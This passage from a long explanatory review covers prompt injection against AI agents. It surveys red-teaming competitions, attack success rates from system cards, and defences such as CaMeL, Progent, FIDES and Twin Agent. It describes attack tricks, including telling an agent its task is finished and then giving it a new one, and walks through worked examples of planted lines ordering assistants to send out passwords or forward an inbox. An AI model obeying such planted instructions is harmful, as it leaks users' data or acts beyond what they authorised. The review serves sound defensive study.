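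He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as announcing that the user's task is finished and then giving the agent a new one. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these were based on differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted the injections by technique, they found that both collections soon stopped gaining new techniques. Training an agent on them would expose it to thousands of examples of one trick and none of others.

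The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. They also repeated the comparison with a different training method and a second model, Llama-8B, for four comparisons in all. The larger collection did worse in three of them, but two of those differences were only one and two tasks, and it did better by one task in the fourth. Repetition is a likely but unproven explanation. The experiment also compared two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it was before training.

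Even so, the results are a reason for caution when a vendor says it has trained its agent on thousands or millions of attacks. The number of different techniques matters more than the number of attack strings, and vendors rarely report the number of techniques.

The same experiments show that an agent can also get a flattering score by doing very little. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B to imitate clean actions, it finished only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Its hijack rates, 15% and 20%, were lower than those of the versions trained with reinforcement learning, which kept more of their usefulness. Any attack success rate should therefore be reported alongside the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

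The system that He and colleagues built, also called PIPETTE, is designed to fix both problems. A language model describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm then breaks these descriptions down into a small set of recurring techniques. The attacker gets an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that the known techniques don't explain. The system keeps updating the set, so a new technique stops earning the extra reward once the attacker has used it for a while. When the agent trains on the results, it gets feedback on individual tokens as well as a pass or fail for the whole task. This helps it learn the difference between obeying an attacker and giving up too early.

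Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per task succeeded on between zero and four of the 40 tasks, depending on which of three models they attacked. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86% before training. These results are promising, but the defence was tested by its own inventors, as were the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Other people should attack it before anyone relies on it.

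### A competition with a concealment rule

A better test lets outsiders attack the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security. Government institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, helped design or sponsor it. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They shared a $40,000 prize pool and didn't know which model they were attacking.

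In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary job and the attacker wrote one piece of the material the agent would read. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled a marketing email. The attacker won if the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

This scenario shows the competition's main innovation, a concealment rule. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Software checked the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored the final message against criteria that included concealment. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the software check. The rule makes the test more realistic because users mostly read only the final answer.

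Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's SecAlign-70B also failed, even though it was trained specifically to resist injection. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all, so developers can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

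These rates are hard to turn into real-world odds. The attackers saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they needed, advantages that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems to understate the agents' vulnerability, because the rates mix experts with beginners and include experiments that people abandoned. Participants sent only 67,634 of their attempts to the judges, and 8,648 of those succeeded, or about one in eight. A skilled attacker who tests an injection in private before sending it would have a success rate closer to that.

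The number of successful attacks on each model also rose steadily with the number of attempts, and didn't level off even for the most robust model. It should have leveled off if the participants had been using up a small number of weaknesses.

### What the system cards show

The best evidence of progress comes from system cards, in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. Of the companies considered here, Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on injection. These are easy to misread because they measure different things. An attempt-level rate is the share of all attacks that worked. A scenario-level rate is the share of situations in which at least one attack worked, so it rises with the number of attempts allowed.

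Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART), which Gray Swan built from attacks that had worked on several models. Gray Swan also ran the test. The usually quoted attack success rates for Opus 4.5 are 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Accounts disagree about what these figures cover. The card has one chart for indirect injection alone and another, with higher rates, that also includes direct injection and jailbreaks. If the quoted figures come from the combined test, they overstate the danger from planted text. In either case, attackers were more likely to succeed when they could make more attempts.

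The table lists these figures alongside later ones. The Claude figures from the 2026 card are for models with extended thinking on, meaning they reason at length before acting.

| Model and test | Who ran it | What the figure counts | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | Gray Swan | A success within 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% | Not reported |
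| Opus 4.5, browser (2025 test) | Anthropic | Share of attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, browser (2026 test) | Anthropic | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 4.8, browser (2026 test) | Anthropic | Scenarios, 10 attempts each | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser (2026 test) | Anthropic | Attempts | 3.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5, browser (2026 test) | Anthropic | Scenarios, 10 attempts each | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
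| Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Anthropic | A success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | Anthropic | A success within 15 attempts | 20.0%, on OpenAI's public service | Not separated |

The two browser tests aren't comparable, because the 2026 test used attacks from professional red-teamers in environments that Anthropic had selected so that the model always saw the attack. The attack success rate without safeguards is about four times as high for Opus 4.8 as for the earlier Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable. Within the 2026 test, Opus 5 is a large improvement over Opus 4.8, and the improvement comes from the model itself. Adding Auto Mode stops nearly all the remaining attacks on both models.

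The browser results also confirm that more capable models aren't always more robust. Claude Mythos 5 is more powerful than Opus 5 in several areas that Anthropic tested, but attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time when it had no safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the group, at 0.93%. Extended thinking also had mixed effects, making Opus 4.8 easier to hijack in the browser but harder to hijack when writing code.

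The comparison with other companies' models comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic adopted it after Claude models did so well on ART that the older test no longer distinguished between them. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic.

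Anthropic ran this comparison itself and has an interest in the result, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some switched on. The gap is probably too large for small differences in set-up to explain. But the attacks came from earlier attacks on other models, so the benchmark shows that Opus 5 resists strong existing attacks and is weaker evidence that it would resist new ones designed for it.

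The coding tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, down from 7.03% against Opus 4.8. But Shade had practised on an earlier set of models, so some of the improvement could come from its unfamiliarity with Opus 5. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported on a bounty programme in which people attacked the newest model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's card.

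Attacks look more successful when counted by scenario than by attempt. The 0.56% of attempts that succeeded broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. With the probes on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, breaking 4 of the 40. For Mythos 5, the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise may be chance, but it means that a filter can stop many attacks without protecting many more scenarios.

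An earlier score of zero successful attacks did not hold up in later testing. In November 2025, Shade made 200 attempts per scenario to hijack Opus 4.5 while it operated a computer through the screen. With extended thinking on, none worked, even without safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark had nothing more to measure and said it would develop stronger attacks. In the 2026 card, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios under the same conditions. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had improved, but the earlier zero had not settled whether a model can be taught to ignore planted instructions.

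### Has Opus 5 solved the problem in the browser?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the result of 0 in 129 as a possible solution. The result is impressive, since Anthropic's red-teamers made 1,290 attempts with strong attacks and never got through Opus 5, while they got through Opus 4.8 once. A user of Claude's browser tools with Auto Mode on is much safer from planted instructions than a user of any comparable product was in 2025.

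These results still don't show that the problem is solved. The test allowed only ten attempts per scenario, whereas an attacker can plant text on thousands of pages, and a low success rate could produce no successes in the test. The card describes attackers refining their injections against the model but doesn't mention tuning them against Auto Mode, and that kind of tuning broke the twelve earlier defences. The 0% result also applies only to products with Auto Mode switched on. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, but Anthropic gives no browser figure for the probes alone, so users without Auto Mode can't tell where their risk falls between 0% and 3.7%.

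The companies are more cautious than the headline. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Companies that sell agents have little reason to exaggerate this problem, which makes their admissions more credible. They don't prove that a solution is impossible, and OpenAI's came before the Opus 5 results.

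Schneier's view has moved a little as well. In August 2025, in a passage that Willison quoted, he wrote that no agentic AI systems were secure against these attacks. In July 2026 he still called general prevention impossible, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". That fits the evidence. Training and filters have made planted instructions fail far more often in the products of a company that has worked hard on these defenses, against attacks its testers knew. An agent with access to a whole mailbox needs another safeguard to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

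## Which system designs give a guarantee, and how do they work?

In a system-level defence, software outside the model, called the harness, decides which tool calls go through, whatever the model has read. This safeguard has to work even while the model is following an attacker's instructions. For example, a hijacked mail assistant can request that the whole mailbox be forwarded, but the harness can block the request. According to Narisetty and colleagues, several research groups have moved since 2024 away from training models to refuse bad instructions and towards limiting what the models can do.

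Ordinary software can apply the same rule to the same call every time, but a model can't be guaranteed to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares a model used as a guard to a hardware security feature that works only 99% of the time. Even a fixed rule guarantees only that the actions it forbids won't happen.

Web developers made a similar change to stop SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form. They fixed the structure of each database query before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database could only treat the text as a value. Better detection of hostile input had not solved the problem. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a prompt doesn't separate commands from data in this way. However, the harness can still fix the structure of a plan or a tool call.

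### Older ideas about limiting access

System-level defences for agents mostly reuse ideas from the 1970s. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The developer of a phone app can list those permissions once, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. On that site, the agent needs permission only to open the issue's page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By that point it has read text from strangers, so its model can no longer safely choose them.

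A reference monitor is a check that every action must pass. Attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it should be simple enough for people to verify. For most agents, the obvious place for it is in the harness, between the model's tool call and the tool. Browser agents are harder because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a click that buys something looks the same to a rule as one that closes a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that clicks produce, where the difference is visible.

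Under Biba integrity, a program that reads low-trust data drops to that level of trust, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. An agent under these rules couldn't authorise a payment after reading a stranger's email until a trusted source, such as the user, approved. This would stop hijacking, but it would also stop a mail assistant from doing much after it opened the inbox. Several of the designs below are attempts to keep the protection without this limitation.

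Information-flow control makes the same idea more precise by labeling individual pieces of data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label: an integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Software keeps the labels attached whenever it copies or combines data. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Anybody who could have written to either file could have influenced the summary, so the summary is labeled as trusted only if both files are.

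### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

The earliest of these designs for language models is the dual-model pattern, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In its example, a user asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads Julia's email also decides what to do next. The dual-model pattern splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and makes tool calls but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.

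The harness passes data between the two models without showing it to the privileged model. It stores Julia's email in a variable, a named container. The quarantined model extracts the action items into another variable, and the privileged model then outputs a command for the harness to add that variable's contents to the list. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

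The quarantined model may still follow the injected instruction within its limits, for example by returning false action items. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the content the model returns. Willison proposed it as a design and reported no test results.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put the dual-model pattern alongside five others. All six isolate untrusted data from the agent's decisions to some degree:

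- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether a file contains an invoice. Another step combines the answers.
- The dual-model pattern is Willison's.
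- In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and sends any untrusted text to an isolated model.
- In context minimisation, the harness removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt, before the model writes its reply.

With map-reduce, an instruction planted in a file can cause that file to be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are classified. With plan-then-execute, an attacker can't add a step to the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that outside software can check the finished plan against fixed rules before running it, and must then stop the agent from changing it. But if the plan is to read tomorrow's calendar and email it to a colleague, a stranger who has sent a meeting invitation can still put words into that email.

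The patterns also limit what agents can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* states that they explicitly stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025). The paper also says that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees (passage reproduced on the website Conffab). A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to decide in advance what the agent is for.

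### Checking every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make that decision separately for each request. It puts a reference monitor with a list of rules in front of the tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else.

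Their running example is a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes three more permissions: reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. These would widen what the agent can do, so they need approval.
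3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. This change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent obeys and tries to send an email. No rule allows that, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an error.
5. The agent carries on and posts the summary to Slack.

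If the malicious email also fools the rule-writing model, the model might propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the new rules with the old ones. The new rules take effect without approval only if they allow no tool calls that the old rules didn't. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

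This doesn't guarantee that the initial rules are good. If the model responds to a vague request by writing a rule that allows email to anyone, the monitor will enforce that rule. A user can also approve a bad expansion of the rules. And an attacker can work within the rules, such as by persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several it is allowed to buy. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, so the Slack summary could still contain false information.

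Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these designs use. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and was released with 629 security test cases, each pairing a task with planted instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings in the benchmark. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. Ordinary code then checks the outcome, such as whether money was transferred, so no model has to judge it.

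With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

The 1.0% is a good result, but it doesn't measure monotonic confinement. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, and this switches off the solver's protection. The figure therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o writes sensible rules. The first set of rules, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews might be manageable in practice for people who read what they approve.

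### Labels that follow the data

Progent checks what a tool call would do but not where its contents came from. A rule that lets the agent post a summary to Slack applies equally to summaries of public news and confidential mail. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, uses information-flow labels to track where the contents came from.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic policies that the harness checks before a tool call:

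- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the details, came from trusted data. This is Biba's rule applied to tool calls.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Each policy on its own leaves a gap. With only the second, a stranger could still use an email to get the agent to needlessly send a confidential file to a colleague who has access to it. With only the first, the agent could send a secret to an outsider, but only on the basis of trusted data, so Costa and colleagues assume the user intended this.

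A single email in the prompt makes everything after it untrusted. Any later tool call might depend on the email's text, so the harness has to block them all. FIDES avoids this by hiding some data from the planning model. When a tool returns something less trusted or more secret than the conversation so far, the harness can store it in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the email to another tool without reading it. Developers can also adjust the first policy, for example by requiring that a message's recipient come from trusted data while letting its text come from a web page.

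Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model check for a request and restrict its output to yes or no. The planning model receives that answer, which lets a stranger influence it by a single bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names into another variable, and the harness passes that variable straight to the calendar. An attacker could create a false appointment but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

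On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks on, none did. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had misjudged, including some in which the attack changed only text. No injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with labels and policy checks either. So the checks provide the security, while the variables are meant to let the agent finish more tasks under those checks.

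The score of zero depends on the labels being right, and labelling was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo used it for at least one injection. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use, and it might wrongly trust a field that outsiders can edit. The test also didn't cover the yes-or-no answers.

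A newer design, Li, Wang and colleagues' *PACE* (2026), combines source tracking with a check of what the user authorised. Li and colleagues explain why inspecting an add-on before installing it may not be enough. For example, a mail skill might contain code that sends whatever text the model gives it, along with written instructions for the model. In a harmless version, the instructions describe a standard template, while in a malicious version they tell the model to include a password. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the two apart. But the monitor can examine the email's contents immediately before it is sent.

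PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict configuration and ran these experiments on a looser one. The looser configuration can restore a call that the source check has blocked, if the user's request covers it.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes furthest in separating the plan from what the agent reads. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python and checks the data going into and out of each step. Like FIDES, it builds on his dual-model pattern.

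Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to the address Marta gave in Thursday's meeting notes." The notes are in a shared file that guests can edit, and one guest has added a line telling AI assistants to search the mailbox for passwords and send them to an outside address.

The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It hasn't received the notes. From the request alone, it writes something like this:

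```
notes   = read_file("Thursday meeting notes")
address = extract("Marta's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

This program is the whole plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, now takes over:

1. It opens the notes and stores them under the name `notes`, with labels for where they came from and who may read them. The planted line is now inside the system, but the model that wrote the plan doesn't read it.
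2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for one email address. That model does read the planted line, and may try to obey it, but it has no tools and can't search the mailbox. The interpreter stores its answer as `address` and copies over the labels from the notes.
3. It opens the budget and labels that too.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the labels against a policy. In this example, the policy is that every recipient of a file must be someone who may read it.

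At that point, the values carry these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that guests can edit | People who attended the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, by way of the quarantined model | People who attended the meeting |
| `budget` | The user's own files | The user, Marta and the finance team |

If the quarantined model has extracted Marta's real address, the email goes out. The order to steal passwords has no effect, because the program has no step that searches the mailbox and nothing in the notes can add one.

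A cleverer attacker could use the planted line to give their own address as Marta's new one, rather than try to add a step. The quarantined model can't detect that this is false, so `address` may well contain the attacker's address when the program reaches its last line. The policy check then has to stop the email, and here it does, because the attacker isn't on the list of people who may read the budget. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can block such an action or ask the user to confirm it.

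The attacker still has some influence. If the planted line gives the address of someone else on the finance team, the check will pass and the budget will go to the wrong colleague. If the file is a brochure that anyone may read, it will go to the attacker, though this does little harm. The difficult case is when Marta is an outside contractor who isn't on the list, because her real address would fail the same check as a false one, and the user would have to tell them apart in a confirmation box.

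FIDES could use a stricter policy that requires the recipient to come from trusted data, but it would then reject any address taken from the notes, including the right one. Both designs can limit where the budget goes if the address is wrong, but neither can determine whether it is wrong.

Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo. That test used a fixed set of attacks, as did the main tests of Progent and FIDES. The better reason for confidence in CaMeL is that you can follow the program and see why the order to steal passwords fails, however the attacker words it.

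### What the proofs cover

Showing that every program is safe takes more than following one by hand. Costa and colleagues prove that labels like those in FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This means that if two runs make the same tool calls in the same order and differ only in the user's secrets, the agent writes the same things to public places in both.

The secrets can still affect which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is over $10,000, the supplier learns something about the balance from getting an email, even if the email doesn't mention the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because preventing it would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read a secret.

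Noninterference is the stronger property, and it covers the supplier's email too. A program has it if changing the secret inputs makes no difference to what the public can observe. Language models are random, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. For any two secrets s and s′ and any public output o:

Pr(o | s) = Pr(o | s′)

The same formula describes protection against hijacking if s and s′ are untrusted inputs and o is an action that only trusted data should decide. It then means that nothing a stranger writes can make the action more or less likely.

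Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a version of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. When a program sends untrusted text to the model, the conversation and all later replies become untrusted. To keep the main conversation trusted, a programmer can copy it, ask about the untrusted text in the copy, and then discard the copy. The answer keeps its untrusted label. This gives the same isolation as the dual-model pattern, but the programmer can arrange it differently for each agent.

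The theorem applies to every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model. CaMeL also runs such code but has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues show ways a secret can leak despite CaMeL's labels. A computer has checked the LLMbda proofs, which cover the same interpreter that calls the model, so the running software has less room than usual to differ from the mathematics.

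The guarantee has limits. It doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, and it holds only if the labels were right to begin with and each tool checks for the right thing. Useful agents also need exceptions, such as permission to use an address from somebody else's notes. LLMbda has a command called `endorse` that marks an untrusted value as trusted, which lets a reviewer find every place where a program makes such an exception. Garby and colleagues prove that these exceptions leave the protection of secrets intact, but an agent that endorses a false address will still treat it as a good one.

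In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The theorem covers only flows that the labels forbid, so the two successful attacks don't contradict it. An endorsement or a loose policy can still permit something harmful.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for many agents. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her availability to anyone who emails to request a meeting. The assistant violates noninterference by revealing private data to strangers, but Alice asked it to. Dongol instead asks how much more an attacker can learn by planting instructions.

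Relative security answers this by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The two have the same plan and the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Call a pair of possible secrets a leak if an attacker can tell them apart by choosing what the agent reads and watching what it does. An agent is relatively secure if:

Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent)

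If an attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and Alice's assistant obeys, this doesn't count as a new leak, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that is a new leak, because a meeting request wouldn't have revealed the code.

Dongol uses this definition to prove that a simple defence works. The monitor permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could use, at or before the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. An agent that summarises an email for Alice would lose its ability to open web pages before it read the email, so it couldn't send her account number out in a web address. If it lost the tool a step after reading the email, an instruction could take effect in between.

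The definition also shows how asking for approval can fail. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then lets the agent send one email. A planted instruction can make the agent send her private data first, and the monitor will then block the reply she approved. It's much safer for the monitor to allow only the exact message Alice saw. Even then, an attacker who can time the agent's emails may learn whether the private data matches her reply.

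These proofs hold only under narrow conditions. The theorem about removing tools assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call and that the user's secrets don't affect when the model follows it. In these proofs, the attacker sees the messages and their order but not their timing. Relative security doesn't measure usefulness, so a monitor that blocks everything satisfies it. It also covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes Alice's files on a stranger's orders could still count as secure.

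The most important restriction on Dongol's definition is that the agent must have a plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the definition compares it with a reference agent that has to follow the same plan. Codex and many other agents choose each tool call after reading the result of the last one, so the definition doesn't apply to them.

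## What do those designs cost, and what do they leave open?

Agents complete fewer tasks and use more computation when they must plan before reading anything untrusted. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Many companies would accept that tradeoff for an agent that handles payments.

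CaMeL reduces task completion more with weaker models, probably because its planner has to write a working program for data it hasn't seen. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 30.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an undefended agent completed 61.9%. Hu, Jacob and colleagues had cut the planner's retries from ten to three to save computation, but CaMeL's inventors had reported only about 35%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, and CaMeL reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of them.

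### When the plan meets a surprise

Even these figures may understate the loss, because AgentDojo suits agents that plan ahead. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the agent can plan to read the file and pay the bill before it opens the file. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

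Real systems are less predictable. In one of their examples, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the agent plans to request invoices from a particular address in the billing system, which replies that the address no longer works. An ordinary agent would look up the new address and carry on, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. A planner could add branches for a few such failures, but not for every one. And if an outside reply determines which branch the agent takes, an attacker who controls the reply can choose the branch.

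*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub projects and everyday chores, and take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first. A defence that ignores all outside instructions therefore fails on these tasks, even though it can do well on AgentDojo.

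These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard (input filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent did badly because the model that writes its rules had trouble identifying which of the larger set of tools the agent would need, and its errors built up until the agent had hardly any useful tools left. DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a model approve departures from it, which allowed it to complete some tasks.

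CaMeL's score of zero partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, since a fixed plan fails on every one of them. The loss in practice depends on what share of real requests are like this. If a third are, and CaMeL completes none of those and 77% of the rest, it would complete about 51% overall.

The test also put designs that ask the user for help at a disadvantage. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. CaMeL and Progent both handle requests that their policies don't cover by asking the user.

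Some AgentDyn researchers also built DRIFT, which did best among the system-level defences. One of them, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote the AutoDojo and NVIDIA papers, so the three papers aren't fully independent. Still, a fall from 53% to 7% or 0% is too large to be explained by a test design that favours DRIFT.

### Buying back the lost tasks

One way to recover the lost tasks is to let a little untrusted information reach the planner. Twin Agent, a design by Hu and colleagues, has an Explore Agent that reads everything but can't take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent that acts but never reads untrusted text directly. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's actions so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. In the coding tests, hints were limited to 100 characters. The idea is that useful hints are usually short, while an injection usually has to be long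 to work on a strong model. A detector also screens each hint.

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on 232 software bugs, with planted instructions in the bug reports. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the planted instructions 97% of the time. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and never followed them. A strict version of the dual-model pattern fixed none, but its acting model received no information from the bug report, so that comparison isn't very informative. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with the same model. On the coding tasks, Twin Agent cost roughly twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

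Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They optimised short malicious hints and planted text that made the Explore Agent pass them on every time. The detector missed at least one hint in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all cases). No attack succeeded when the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, which suggests luck played a part, but an attacker can also try more than once. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. A developer who chooses it over CaMeL gains the extra tasks but gets a low failure rate instead of a bound on the damage.

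Type-directed privilege separation uses a narrower channel. An unprivileged agent turns outside text into data of approved types, such as dates or numbers, and only this data reaches the agent that acts. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) warns that developers must build these types into each application and that the acting agent can lose context it needs.

Xiang and colleagues think that general-purpose agents will need a model to make some security decisions, because no fixed rule can determine whether a new web address is a sensible replacement for an old one. They would show that model only a structured description of the proposed change, never the raw page. They concede that this design rules out a complete guarantee, and aim instead to block simple attacks and make sophisticated ones take a lot of effort. This is a reasonable goal for an agent that does odd jobs, but it is weaker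 than the guarantee that attracted people to system-level defences.

### What still gets through

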